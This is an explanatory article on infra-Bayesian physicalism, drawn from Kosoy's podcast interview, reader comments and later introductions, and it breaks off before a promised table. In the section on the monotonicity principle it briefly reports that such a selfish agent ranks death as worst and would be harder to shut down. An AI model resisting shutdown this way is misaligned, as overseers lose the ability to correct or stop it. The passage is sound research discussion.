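# Infra-Bayesian physicalism: how it was explained, received and criticised

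## The theory as Kosoy explained it to Daniel Filan

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and make decisions when it is itself part of the world it is learning about. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it on 30 November 2021 in a long post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The theory belongs to agent foundations, the part of that research that studies what an ideal reasoner would be. Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The post built on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that she and Appel had put online in 2020.

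The post consists largely of definitions and propositions. A much plainer account appeared on 5 April 2022 in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast about research on the risks of advanced AI. The host, Daniel Filan, took Kosoy through the theory from the beginning and mentioned that people were putting off reading the posts because they looked mathematical.

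### Sets of probabilities in place of a single one

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as it makes observations. Most theorems that guarantee good predictions in the long run assume that the true environment is on the list, but for an agent in the real world it almost certainly isn't. This situation is called non-realizability, and infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to prove useful things about agents that face it.

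The central idea is that a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that every blend of two members is also a member. For a single yes-or-no event, such a set is an interval of probabilities. In Filan's first interview with Kosoy, from March 2021, her example was a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45. Uncertainty that no single probability describes is called Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges each option by its worst case over the set. If a bet on that event wins $10 or loses $5, it is worth $1.75 on average at 0.45 but loses 50 cents on average at 0.3, so the agent declines. A Bayesian who settled on the midpoint would expect to gain about 60 cents and would accept.

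The idea is much older than Kosoy and Appel's work. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Isaac Levi called these sets credal sets and that the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around them. It adds that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had combined this tradition with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards. They also broadened what the sets could contain. Unlike an ordinary credal set, an infra-Bayesian set can contain probabilities with a constant attached, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. The constant records what the agent stood to gain if events had gone differently. Without it, Kosoy explained in 2021, an agent that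 updated on an observation could abandon the plan it had rightly made beforehand.

Filan raised an objection using an example he and Kosoy had discussed the year before. An agent sees one bit, a zero or a one, every day. It has sensible hypotheses about the even-numbered bits but no idea about the odd ones. Filan asked why the agent couldn't average over everything the odd bits might do, get a single ordinary probability distribution, and remain a Bayesian.

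Kosoy answered that it is unclear what such an average would mean in an infinite-dimensional space, but that the main problem is that an average is again a single distribution. Its guarantees cover only environments that match something in the agent's prior, its starting set of beliefs. If the agent treats the odd bits as fair coin flips but a third of them are ones, the guarantee fails for the even bits as well as the odd ones.

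In a made-up example, the even bits are always zero and a tenth of the odd bits are ones. Hypothesis A predicts the even bits exactly and treats the odd bits as fair coin flips. Hypothesis B wrongly gives each even bit a 10% chance of being one, but it gives each odd bit a 20% chance, which is closer to the true 10% than A's 50%. B gains more on the odd days than it loses on the even days, so the evidence favours it by an average factor of about 1.25 for every pair of days. After a hundred pairs, B leads by several billion to one. The agent is then almost certain of B, even though B is wrong about the even bits, which the agent could have predicted.

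An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold the hypothesis "the even bits are zero and the odd bits could be anything", represented as the set of all distributions that fit that description. The agent plans cautiously, as though an adversary were choosing the environment from this set. If the true environment is in the set, the agent gets at least the expected utility it calculated for the worst distribution. This guarantee holds even if the odd bits follow no pattern that a computer could generate.

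### An agent inside the world it studies

Non-realizability is unavoidable for an agent that belongs to the world it is modelling. A complete model of that world would have to include the agent and its model, and Kosoy said in the 2021 interview that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". MIRI uses the term "naturalized induction" for the problem of how such an agent should learn when there is no fixed boundary between itself and everything else.

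The standard models do have a boundary. The best known is AIXI, an idealised, uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment and favours the simpler ones. AIXI sends out actions and receives observations, and nothing else passes between it and the world. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) illustrated what this model leaves out. A real AI can fall into a volcano, which would destroy the machine rather than just feed unhelpful data to its sensors. People can easily imagine a pill that alters their memories, but a Cartesian agent has no hypotheses in which the world alters or destroys the agent itself.

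Kosoy's main complaint to Filan concerned the hypotheses a Cartesian agent has. They must describe the world in terms of what the agent will observe, but the laws of physics describe it in terms of quantum fields or particles. The agent therefore needs a bridge rule, which translates the physical description into its own observations, such as the pixels of a particular camera. This translation is enormously complicated, and physicists can say that their theories are simple and elegant because they leave it out. The complexity is a problem for the agent because it relies on Occam's razor, giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

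Filan asked whether one could treat the agent as Cartesian anyway and not worry too much. Kosoy replied with an example in which someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI might now consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds as long as some pixel is lit, but that the fine-structure constant (a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes when all of them go black. Any scientist would dismiss this at once, but for a Cartesian agent the exception adds little complexity, because "all pixels black" is a very short description in the language of its observations. If the exception takes ten extra bits to write down, the amended hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the agent saw before the towel fell counts against it. In the language of particles, the exception would have to specify this one camera,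 which would reduce the hypothesis's weight to practically nothing.

One towel would refute that hypothesis, but the agent would still face the same doubt about every other event that is easy to describe from its own point of view. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Marcus Ogren calls this the problem of privilege and gives it as the main motivation for IBP. Kosoy also blames bridge rules for malign priors, which can lead an agent to conclude that it is in a manipulator's simulation.

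Her other example was the agent's own origin. Evolution explains why people exist, and people use that explanation when they reason about the world. A Cartesian agent defines everything through its own experience, so its framework doesn't include events from before it existed, and it cannot ask what brought it about. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had earlier tried to extend AIXI to handle such problems, but Kosoy thought their solution had its own faults and had not been developed much further.

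### A joint belief about physics and programs

IBP removes the bridge rule from the hypothesis. The hypothesis describes the universe from outside, and the agent then has to work out where it is in that universe.

Such a description has a physical part and a computational part. The physical part is a set, written Φ, of all the ways the universe could be across space and time. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the universe in terms of quantum fields and another in terms of tennis balls. The computational part is a set, written Γ, of lists that each assign an output to every program. Only one list gives the right answers, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. Ogren's examples of questions a list might settle include what 7×9 is, whether 13872901381 is prime, and how a program that simulates all your neurons would respond to a given sensory input. Some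 programs never halt and so have no output. The lists assign them one anyway, but Kosoy told Filan that this is harmless because the agent will never get evidence about it either way.

A hypothesis is a joint belief about Φ and Γ, and the connections between the two matter most. Suppose you run a program on your laptop. You don't know what the program will output or what number will appear on the screen, but you are sure that the two will match. Kosoy calls this entanglement. The agent doesn't need to be told in advance which physical events correspond to which programs. It starts from a prior that favours simple hypotheses of every kind, including those with no entanglement, and its experience narrows them down.

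In the formal version, the joint belief is again a convex set of "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one.

### When a program counts as running

Kosoy uses a counterfactual test for whether a universe runs a program. The first step is to suppose, within a hypothesis, that the program outputs 0, which means keeping only the members of the set that give zero probability to any other output. The second step is to do the same for output 1. If the physical world looks the same both times, there is no reason to say that the program is running. If the two versions of the physical world don't overlap at all, the program is certainly running. Partial overlap gives something in between.

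The bridge transform applies this test to everything at once. It takes a belief about Φ and Γ and adds a third component, a subset of Γ containing the lists of outputs that the physical world leaves open. Ogren uses 7×9 as an example. If every list in the subset gives 63, that computation is running somewhere. If one list gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7×9 into a working calculator, done it in their head, or set out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

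The simplest case has one program with two possible outputs and can be worked out by hand. Suppose the program affects the colour of a lamp, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

| | Lamp red | Lamp green |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the program is not running, it must be possible to switch its output without disturbing anything physical. So the probability of "not running, and the lamp is red" is at most 0.3, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.3. The probability of "not running, and the lamp is green" is at most 0.1, the smaller of 0.1 and 0.7. The probability that the program is not running is therefore at most their sum, 0.4.

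Kosoy and Appel proved the general rule for one program with two outputs (Proposition 2.6 of their post). The upper limit is one minus the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Here the gap is 0.6, so the limit is 0.4.

The following mechanism would produce these numbers. With probability 0.6, the program's output sets the lamp's colour, red for 0 and green for 1. With probability 0.4, the output has no effect and the lamp turns red three times out of four. Output 0 then gives red with probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and output 1 gives red with probability 0.3, as in the table. No mechanism in which the output set the colour less often could reproduce both rows. The limit is zero if the lamp always shows the output, and one if the odds are the same for both outputs.

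The probability that the program is not running is at most 0.4 and could be as low as zero, because the lamp may have finer structure, missing from this description, that depends on the output. An agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. This asymmetry leads to the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never increase the loss.

### How the agent finds itself

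An agent here is a program that takes the history of its past actions and observations and returns the next action. A program can be written to have access to its own source code, using a standard trick called quining. An IBP agent can therefore search a hypothetical universe for its own code and work out which inputs the code is receiving there. Those inputs are what the agent should expect to observe if that universe is the real one.

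Kosoy gave the example of checking whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The check is to suppose that the agent's program, with "red room" as its latest input, outputs an instruction to lift the left hand, and then to suppose that it outputs an instruction to lift the right hand instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room even if it doesn't specify how light becomes pixels.

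The towel is no longer a problem. Seen from outside, the camera is one piece of matter among many, and a law of physics that made a special exception for it would take far too long to describe. It also makes sense to ask how the agent came to exist, since a universe may or may not contain it. If a universe doesn't, Kosoy said, the agent can more or less ignore that universe, because nothing it does will matter there. Hypotheses that make the agent's existence likely, through evolution or a team of engineers, have more influence on its choices.

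The agent makes those choices using the same kind of counterfactual. For each policy, a complete plan of what to do after every possible history, the agent supposes that its own code follows that policy and works out the worst-case expected loss. It then picks the policy with the lowest such loss.

Someone might run the agent's code with invented memories, and an agent that had to allow for this could never trust its past, so it could never learn. Kosoy and Appel address this by making the agent responsible only for copies with a continuous history, meaning that the universe also ran every earlier step and the agent would have taken the actions it remembers. Dreamless sleep doesn't break this continuity, because the sequence of observations resumes afterwards. Similarly, if the agent uses a computer for experiments, it is responsible only for histories in which that computer has returned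 correct results. Both conditions are meant to make learning guarantees possible, although the post did not prove any.

Filan noticed that this way of locating the agent has a consequence for anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Suppose one universe contains a single copy of you and another contains ten. Some philosophers hold that you are ten times as likely to be in the second. The test for a running program gives the same result in both universes, because it depends only on whether the world would look different if the program's output were different. Kosoy agreed that the number of identical copies does not matter to an IBP agent, and she doubts that it is even well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how to count them if they stand side by side, or how to count a single computer that calculates every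 byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or one with thicker wires.

Her examples show that there is no sharp rule for counting copies in borderline cases. They are less persuasive about clear cases, such as two machines on different continents, which one can still count as two. IBP has the advantage of not requiring a count. It does distinguish copies that observe different things, so a universe that runs you in both a red room and a green one contains two versions of you.

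### What the agent can care about

A Cartesian agent's loss function, the score it tries to minimize, depends on its own actions and observations. This is awkward, Kosoy told Filan, because people care about many things they never observe, such as the suffering of strangers. In IBP, the loss function depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent wants the universe to run its own source code on inputs that amount to a nice bath and tasty food. A more generous agent might treat a whole society as one large computation, made up of people and their interactions, and prefer some versions of it to others.

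Filan asked about an agent that only wants paperclips. Defining its loss on the physical state would require another bridge rule, with all the same faults, because the physical state consists of quarks or fields and the hypothesis would need a rule for translating those into paperclips. Kosoy instead proposed choosing a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition. The agent then wants the universe to run the computations that make up that model, with many paperclips in them.

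An IBP agent therefore values a thing and a simulation of it equally. Filan tested this with two worlds. World A runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical universe. World B runs on classical mechanics and contains a classical computer that simulates a quantum one. Filan asked whether an IBP agent could prefer one world to the other. Kosoy said it could not, because it is indifferent to how a computation is physically carried out. It also could not want chairs if the world turned out to be classical and sofas if it turned out to be quantum.

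This position is computationalism about value, and Kosoy acknowledged that some people will object to it. She also called it liberating, because the agent no longer has to worry about whether its world is real or simulated. She asked why anyone's fondness for trees should depend on whether the universe is ultimately made of strings or quarks. Her stronger argument is the one about paperclips. Someone who thinks a real tree is worth more than a simulated one has to say what makes it a tree in terms of physics, which requires a bridge rule.

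## Readers' difficulties and questions

Many commenters on Kosoy and Appel's post wanted to understand it and could not. One, who was interested in naturalized induction, was "very very confused" about infra-Bayesianism and blamed a "giant wall of math that you have no intuition for". This reader had found ordinary Bayesianism easier because they had seen lots of basic examples of it. They thought working through the hard maths would probably succeed eventually, but they also needed the time for other topics.

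Kosoy replied that Appel was working on a textbook. Another reader wanted a much simpler post first, to "explain why infrabayes matters like I'm 5, basically without math". This reader had heard people try to learn the theory and worried that Kosoy and Appel "keep overshooting in complexity". The next commenter already felt clear about why the theory mattered and just wanted a gentle introduction to the maths.

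Some readers lost track of the notation, some needed worked examples, and some did not know what they would gain by working through the material.

### Notation

One reader asked for an explanation of the monotonicity principle "without referring to any symbols or operators", because they had forgotten what the new symbols meant soon after reading their definitions. The reader liked the post's discussion section, and advised the authors to explain each symbol again whenever they used it.

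Kosoy pointed out that the post has a notation section and a glossary. The glossary helps readers who have forgotten what a letter stands for, but many of its entries define one new term using another. For instance, it defines a homogenous ultracontribution as a "closed convex downwards closed set of contributions". Kosoy's answer in a few sentences of ordinary English did help, and the reader said it had supplied the missing piece.

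Infra-Bayesianism was already hard to follow before IBP. Ten months before IBP appeared, Adam Shimi (2021) wrote *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* to make the original 2020 posts easier to follow. Shimi thought the posts gave good intuitions, and blamed the difficulty on the theory's complexity and on links to earlier research that were mentioned too quickly. Following the maths had meant switching between twenty Wikipedia pages. Shimi's main simplification was to assume a finite number of possible outcomes, so that a measure is just a list of numbers and linear algebra can replace functional analysis. Kosoy and Appel also kept to finite sets in the IBP post, so the difficulty there comes more from definitions that build on one another than from advanced analysis.

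Thomas Larsen (2022), in *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, told a puzzled reader that they weren't missing anything obvious and that the framework was "genuinely very complicated".

David Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) departs furthest from the notation. In March 2023 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and other people added $980. Wentworth (2023) reported that nobody had done exactly what he asked, but he gave Matolcsi 75% of the money. He called Matolcsi's piece the only introduction he had seen with a significantly different conceptual frame from the original.

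In Matolcsi's version, the adversary is a malevolent deity called Murphy, who can read the agent's mind but has to obey some law. This law corresponds to the convex set in the formal theory, and the agent spends its life learning what the law is. The agent looks for a policy that, under any law it considers possible, does nearly as well as if it had known the law from the start.

### Worked examples

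In March 2022, Abram Demski advertised in *Job Offering* for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism. He found the theory very promising but thought it had a "communication problem". Several people had told him that they "bounced off" the existing posts, and he suspected that almost everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and still could not use the ideas confidently in his own research. Someone had also posted to ask whether the infra-Bayesian physicalism post had been overlooked.

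The advertised job was to master the mathematics, write a new account from the ground up, and help with a textbook and exercises. Readers' suggestions included a page of frequently asked questions, a recorded talk, a piece consisting only of examples, and a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages. One reader still could not say in words what an inframeasure was. Someone replied with a good short description: a generalization of sets of probability distributions that has a workable update rule. But they had forgotten why one can't just update every distribution in the set. Kosoy explained that plans made before an observation can then conflict with plans made after it. A reader later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced anything, and the answer was "Yes", with no details.

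Several sets of examples followed. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), by a blogger called Jan, applied the update rule to one case. Jan found that an agent's updates become extremely sensitive to outliers if it cares a lot about things that its past observations make unlikely. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (September 2022), by Diffractor (Appel's username), Parker and Garrod, was a problem sheet on inframeasures. They conceded that it was "a bit distant from much of the later work" and promised more.

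A beginners' video series came out the same month. Its makers had spent about 400 hours between them learning the theory, with Appel as their mentor, and then 320 hours writing, filming and editing. The time they spent learning is a fair measure of how hard the material was, even for people with unusually good help.

Appel had begun a "living textbook", to be updated as the theory developed. Someone preparing a course asked whether a public version existed. Appel recommended the exercises instead, but these had not yet been released because their difficulty was uneven and few people had worked through all of them and sent feedback. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index, which runs to April 2025, lists neither the textbook nor a second problem sheet. *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023), written at roughly high-school level, also came out unfinished. Its author called it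 "80%-baked" and was still writing the answers.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is the fullest replacement. Over five parts, it moves from ordinary reinforcement learning to replacing single probability distributions with sets of distributions, and then to decision problems in which something predicts the agent's choice. Kosoy and Appel now recommend it to newcomers. In a note at the top of their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), they advise against starting there, because the notation is obsolete and they did not design the sequence for teaching.

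### What a reader would gain

Filan told Kosoy that people weren't sure what they would get out of reading the posts, and invited her to make the case for reading them. She answered that non-realizability lies behind several puzzles about AI. If a predictor simulates an agent, the agent cannot also simulate the predictor. Several agents trying to predict each other can't all have the true situation among their hypotheses. The same difficulty arises when an agent modifies itself or builds a successor smarter than it is.

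This is a good answer for readers who already worry about those puzzles, but it does little for others. A mathematician who replied to Demski's advertisement had once been excited about mathematical work on alignment. This reader had tried to read the posts but gave up, and couldn't tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about.

Gelb's first part, *What Is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, makes the case with a bet. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, each with an even chance of "yes". The player can decline to bet, or bet on an answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong.

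Bob, a Bayesian, thinks his answer has no influence on the truth and that he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain five cents a round. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick one he will get wrong. Bob therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a hypothesis that is a set of every way Omega might choose, rather than settling on one belief about it. For any bet she could make, she would lose on average under at least one of them. She loses nothing by declining, so she declines. One reader called the post the best explanation of the subject they had seen. It shows what the sets are for and what goes wrong without them, using no maths harder than fractions.

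For years, though, few people could judge the work because such explanations were scarce. A reviewer on LessWrong named the 2020 sequence as their favourite agent-foundations work of that year, "without actually understanding it". Another commenter observed that the theory had received very little discussion because hardly anyone could evaluate Kosoy's claims directly, although those who did discuss it seemed impressed. Such approval is stronger evidence of the authors' reputation than of the theory's correctness.

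### Plainer accounts of IBP itself

Almost all of these efforts explain infra-Bayesianism, not IBP. Gelb's five parts don't cover IBP, although the last one introduces contributions, the building blocks of IBP's hypotheses. The main exceptions are Filan's interview and Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Ogren's post, which came out more than three years after the theory did, explains the basics both rigorously and informally.

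In a comment under the IBP post, a reader reconstructed the bridge transform in plain words, using soap bubbles to show how beliefs about physics and about programs can be connected. Seeing bubbles form spheres might persuade you that a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume, and so that a program trying to prove this will succeed.

The reader then gave a small example, in which a hypothesis allows three possible lists of program outputs, X, Y and Z, if the physical world is A, but only X and Y if it is B. The set of lists that the bridge transform attaches to B can contain X and Y but never Z, because the physical facts in B rule Z out. The set for A can contain all three, in which case the physical facts rule out none of them. The reader marked parts of this account as guesses, but the example matches the formal definition. It also shows the asymmetry behind the monotonicity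 principle, since the transform always allows smaller sets as well, in which the physical facts rule out more lists.

Another commenter had followed the formalism and could see that IBP gave consistent answers to various philosophical questions. They rated it a "plausible guess", but could not arrive at it from their own intuitions about when a physical process carries out a computation. They wanted someone to analyse a confusion such as "does logic or physics come first?" and show how the theory resolves it. Without that, they saw no reason to believe that the universe really contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

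Kosoy said that writing such an account was a job for someone else. She judges a philosophical claim by whether one can build an elegant, coherent mathematical theory around it that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. She thinks explaining people's intuitions is useful evidence, but that it gets mixed up with the details of human psychology. Her test can show that a theory is worth taking seriously, but several incompatible theories might pass it, and the commenter was asking for a reason to choose this one.

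### Whether ordinary probability would do

One reader asked whether a similar theory could use ordinary probability. Kosoy answered that it could not, because the bridge transform would then imply, more or less, that every program is always running.

Suppose a lamp is red half the time, whatever a certain program outputs, and the agent gives outputs 0 and 1 a probability of exactly one half each. The lamp reveals nothing about the program, so it ought to be possible that the program isn't running. For the theory to allow this, the agent must be able to move all the probability onto output 0, leave the lamp as it was, and still be within its original hypothesis. But the hypothesis fixes the probability of output 0 at one half, so the change falls outside it and the program counts as running. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the output avoids this problem because its hypothesis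 includes every probability from zero to one.

A single distribution over its own behaviour would also lead the agent to make bad decisions. When the agent evaluates a policy, it discards the probability it had given to doing anything else, and the discarded probability counts as zero loss. It would therefore tend to favour policies simply because it had thought itself unlikely to follow them. Kosoy called this "Nirvana", the 2020 sequence's name for the imaginary reward an agent receives for contradicting a prediction of its behaviour.

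This answer gives a reason for using sets of distributions that has nothing to do with caution. It also means that newcomers can't skip infra-Bayesianism and go straight to IBP.

### Whether the theory needs physical states

Another reader was puzzled by Φ, the set of possible physical states in each hypothesis. The agent drops Φ before it calculates its loss, so the reader asked why the agent couldn't start with beliefs about Γ, the possible lists of program outputs, and leave physics out.

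Kosoy replied that beliefs about outputs alone are not enough, because the agent's loss and its choices also depend on which computations the universe runs. One could start with beliefs about both the outputs and which computations run, but would then have to choose a prior. Arguably the right prior comes from favouring simple hypotheses about physics and computation together, then applying the bridge transform to them.

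While answering, she noticed that the agent might instead directly favour simple hypotheses about outputs and which computations are running, as long as it considered only those that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. The result might be about the same. "So, maybe we can reformulate the framework to get rid of Φ", she wrote, though this version would still use the bridge transform. She added that the best prior for general intelligence is a big open problem and that specifying it might require Φ after all.

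This is a large concession for a theory with "physicalism" in its name, but it fits Kosoy's view that computations are the right terms for describing what an agent values. It puts IBP's appeal to simplicity at risk, because IBP's answer to the towel over the camera relies on the laws of physics being short when stated in physical terms. A version without Φ would have to show that they stay short when stated in terms of computations, and her reply did not settle whether they do.

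### Frequentism

Commenting on a post of one of Kosoy's interviews with Filan, a reader suggested that infra-Bayesianism might be compatible with frequentism, the view that a probability is the frequency an event settles at over many trials. Kosoy agreed. One problem for frequentists is that the frequency may never settle, and nobody can run an infinite series of identical experiments. She said infra-Bayesianism arguably solves this by taking all the values the frequency keeps returning to, along with every weighted average of them.

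A sequence of coin flips from Gelb's first part illustrates this. It runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time, so the share of heads swings between about one third and two thirds forever. Gelb uses the sequence against a Bayesian who assumes the coin has a fixed bias. At the end of each run, this Bayesian gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't come up at all in the next run. On Kosoy's proposal, the probability of heads is the whole interval from one third to two thirds.

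She preferred to call infra-Bayesianism a synthesis of frequentism and Bayesianism. It can offer long-run guarantees, as frequentism does, but it also keeps Bayesian priors and updates. It can therefore define a best policy even for a prior so broad that the agent could never learn which of its hypotheses is true.

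## The objection that more computation can never be worse

Kosoy summarised the monotonicity principle as, roughly speaking, "the more computations the universe runs, the better". Running an extra program can lower an IBP agent's loss or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The agent therefore can't want a program not to run, even if it simulates someone being tortured. Kosoy told Filan this was the "weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework".

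### Where the principle comes from

This preference is an unintended consequence of two other features of Kosoy and Appel's theory. Their agents can never be certain that a program isn't running, and they judge their options by the worst case.

The uncertainty arises because one can describe the same universe at many levels of detail, such as tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields. A finer description can reveal programs that a coarser one left out. If you describe an office as desks and people, you miss whatever the computers are calculating. Kosoy and Appel wanted a finer description to narrow down the agent's beliefs about which programs are running without ever contradicting them. So the agent can't conclude from a coarse description that a program isn't running, because a finer one might show that it is. The agent also never knows that it has reached the finest level. Kosoy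 said that, for all it can tell, something beneath quantum fields could encode lots of suffering humans.

Suppose the agent would prefer a program not to run. In the worst case the program is running, and this remains possible whatever the agent does. No action improves the worst case, so the preference has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

Kosoy and Appel proved the general rule as Proposition 3.1 of their 2021 post, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The loss that the agent acts on in a given situation is the highest loss among all situations in which at least the same programs are running. If a program's absence has a loss of 5 and its running has a loss of 9, the agent acts on a loss of 9 either way, because when the program is absent the agent takes the higher of the two. It is therefore indifferent and wouldn't accept even 0.01 of extra loss to stop the program. With the numbers reversed,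 the agent acts on a loss of 9 when the program is absent and 5 when it is running, so it would accept up to 4 of extra loss to get the program started.

The same thing happens when the evidence is partial. The lamp in the earlier example implied at least a 60% chance that a program was running. If the agent likes the program (a loss of 5 when it runs and 9 when it doesn't), the worst case is that the chance is only 60%, and the expected loss is 6.6. If the agent dislikes the program, the worst case is that it is certainly running, so the loss is 9 even though there could be up to a 40% chance that it isn't running.

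### Death as the worst outcome

Kosoy illustrated the principle for a reader with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe can run neither experience, either one alone, or both. Writing L for the loss, the principle requires:

- L(neither) ≥ L(red) and L(neither) ≥ L(green)
- L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(green) ≥ L(both)

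Having no experiences is therefore the worst outcome or tied for worst, and having both is the best or tied for best. The reader wondered whether the principle set a baseline and the agent's real values were then added to it. Kosoy said the principle was only a set of inequalities and allows any loss function that satisfies them. The agent can still much prefer red to green.

Suppose, though, that someone dislikes the green room so much that they would rather not exist than be in it. The middle column below gives a loss function that expresses this preference, and the last column applies Proposition 3.1 to it.

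| Experiences the universe runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Red only | 1 | 5 |
| Green only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent now treats non-existence as no better than the green room. It also sees no advantage in experiencing only the red room, because it can't rule out that the universe is running the green one somewhere as well.

In general, death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and extra copies of itself can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel noted that this would make such an agent harder to shut down. Their loss function for selfish agents has both properties because it scores a life that ends early as though it had continued in the worst possible way, and counts only the best-off copy if there are several. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values, and creating another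 world unconnected to this one can never do harm.

Filan asked about two programs, one a happy man and the other a person who wishes they didn't exist. The agent can't dislike either, though Filan suggested it would have to like both or dislike both. It can prefer a universe with only the happy man to one with only the unhappy person, because neither universe contains everything that runs in the other. It would therefore turn an unhappy life into a happy one if it could. But it never has a reason to prevent the unhappy life if nothing else would change.

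### Lives worse than nothing

People make judgements that the principle rules out. Someone dying in pain that no drug relieves may reasonably want to die sooner. A couple may decide not to conceive a child who would live for a few months in agony. Almost everyone thinks it would be terrible to create a person only to torture them, and would still think so if the victim lived in a separate universe and nobody else ever found out. An IBP agent can't act on any of these judgements. Its designers can't fix this by choosing its values more carefully, because the agent will behave as though its loss function obeyed the principle.

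One reader asked Kosoy how the framework could then model humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the destruction of the universe. She replied, "The short answer is, I don't know".

She and Appel had raised the problem themselves. They thought that preferences violating the principle seemed coherent, and that humans arguably have such preferences. In a footnote to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, they described how the principle could cause harm in practice. An AI serving several users might try to satisfy them all by creating a separate world for each. One user, Alice, might get a world containing things that another user, Bob, considers atrocities, and the AI would not count them as bad for Bob.

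The post listed four possible responses and presented the first as the most plausible. According to that response, perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make humans perfect physicalists, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human preferences might therefore have to describe Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. For instance, it might need an extra component to predict which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.

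This could explain some selfish preferences. If I care about which copy I will be, it matters to me that one of them is suffering, even if another is well off. It explains less of our concern for other people. Someone who thinks it would be bad to create a tortured stranger isn't wondering whether they will be that stranger, and doesn't need to hold a mistaken view about minds and physics.

Another possibility was that the formalism was flawed. Kosoy and Appel mentioned a "cheap way to escape monotonicity", which was to keep only the beliefs in which as few programs as possible are running. They rejected it because a finer description could then contradict a coarser one, and they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

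They also suggested that nobody can be certain what death is like. An agent has never died before, so a reasonable agent gives some probability to an afterlife, and death then ranks above the worst possible outcome. On this view, a preference for dying would really be a belief that death may not be the end. But many people who want to die expect no afterlife and want to feel nothing, so this response has to attribute to them a belief they would deny.

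The remaining option was to accept the principle and its odd consequences. Whichever response was right, Kosoy and Appel thought it worth continuing to study agents that obey the principle. That work might lead them to a natural version of the theory without the principle, if one existed.

About a year later, Kosoy reviewed the post. She had found no new problems with the framework but had made little progress on the old ones. She called the apparent conflict between the principle and human preferences the strongest objection to it, and wrote that every solution she knew of "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". But IBP was still her best guess about naturalized induction, and about the kind of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become.

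One commenter found it easier to accept that more computation can never be worse. The commenter suggested that evolution gave people parts of the mind obsessed with avoiding intense suffering, because suffering usually meant a much lower chance of leaving descendants. A preference for not existing would then be an unintended side effect, and it might not survive unlimited reflection. The commenter called this explanation "pretty handwave-y". Even if it is true, it doesn't show that the preference is a mistake, because evolution also gave people their wish to survive, and the same argument would discredit that.

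### Matolcsi's argument against infra-Bayesianism

In April 2023 David Matolcsi, who had explained infra-Bayesianism using a malevolent deity called Murphy, argued that the problem was not specific to IBP. He thought infra-Bayesianism leads to the monotonicity principle even without physicalism, given one plausible moral assumption.

Matolcsi assumes that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person grows more slowly than the number of copies. His reasons resemble Kosoy's for ignoring the number of copies altogether, but his assumption is much weaker than her view. It allows badness to grow without limit, for example with the square root or the logarithm of the number of copies.

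He then imagined an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a new person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has no information on, such as the insides of quarks, so it assumes that quarks already contain a vast number of copies of this same person being tortured in the same way. One more copy therefore adds almost nothing. Ice cream is good, so in the worst case the quarks contain none, and the child's ice cream counts in full.

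Suppose the badness of torture is a million times the square root of the number of copies, and the value of ice cream is the square root of the number of copies. The table shows how much badness or value one more copy of each adds.

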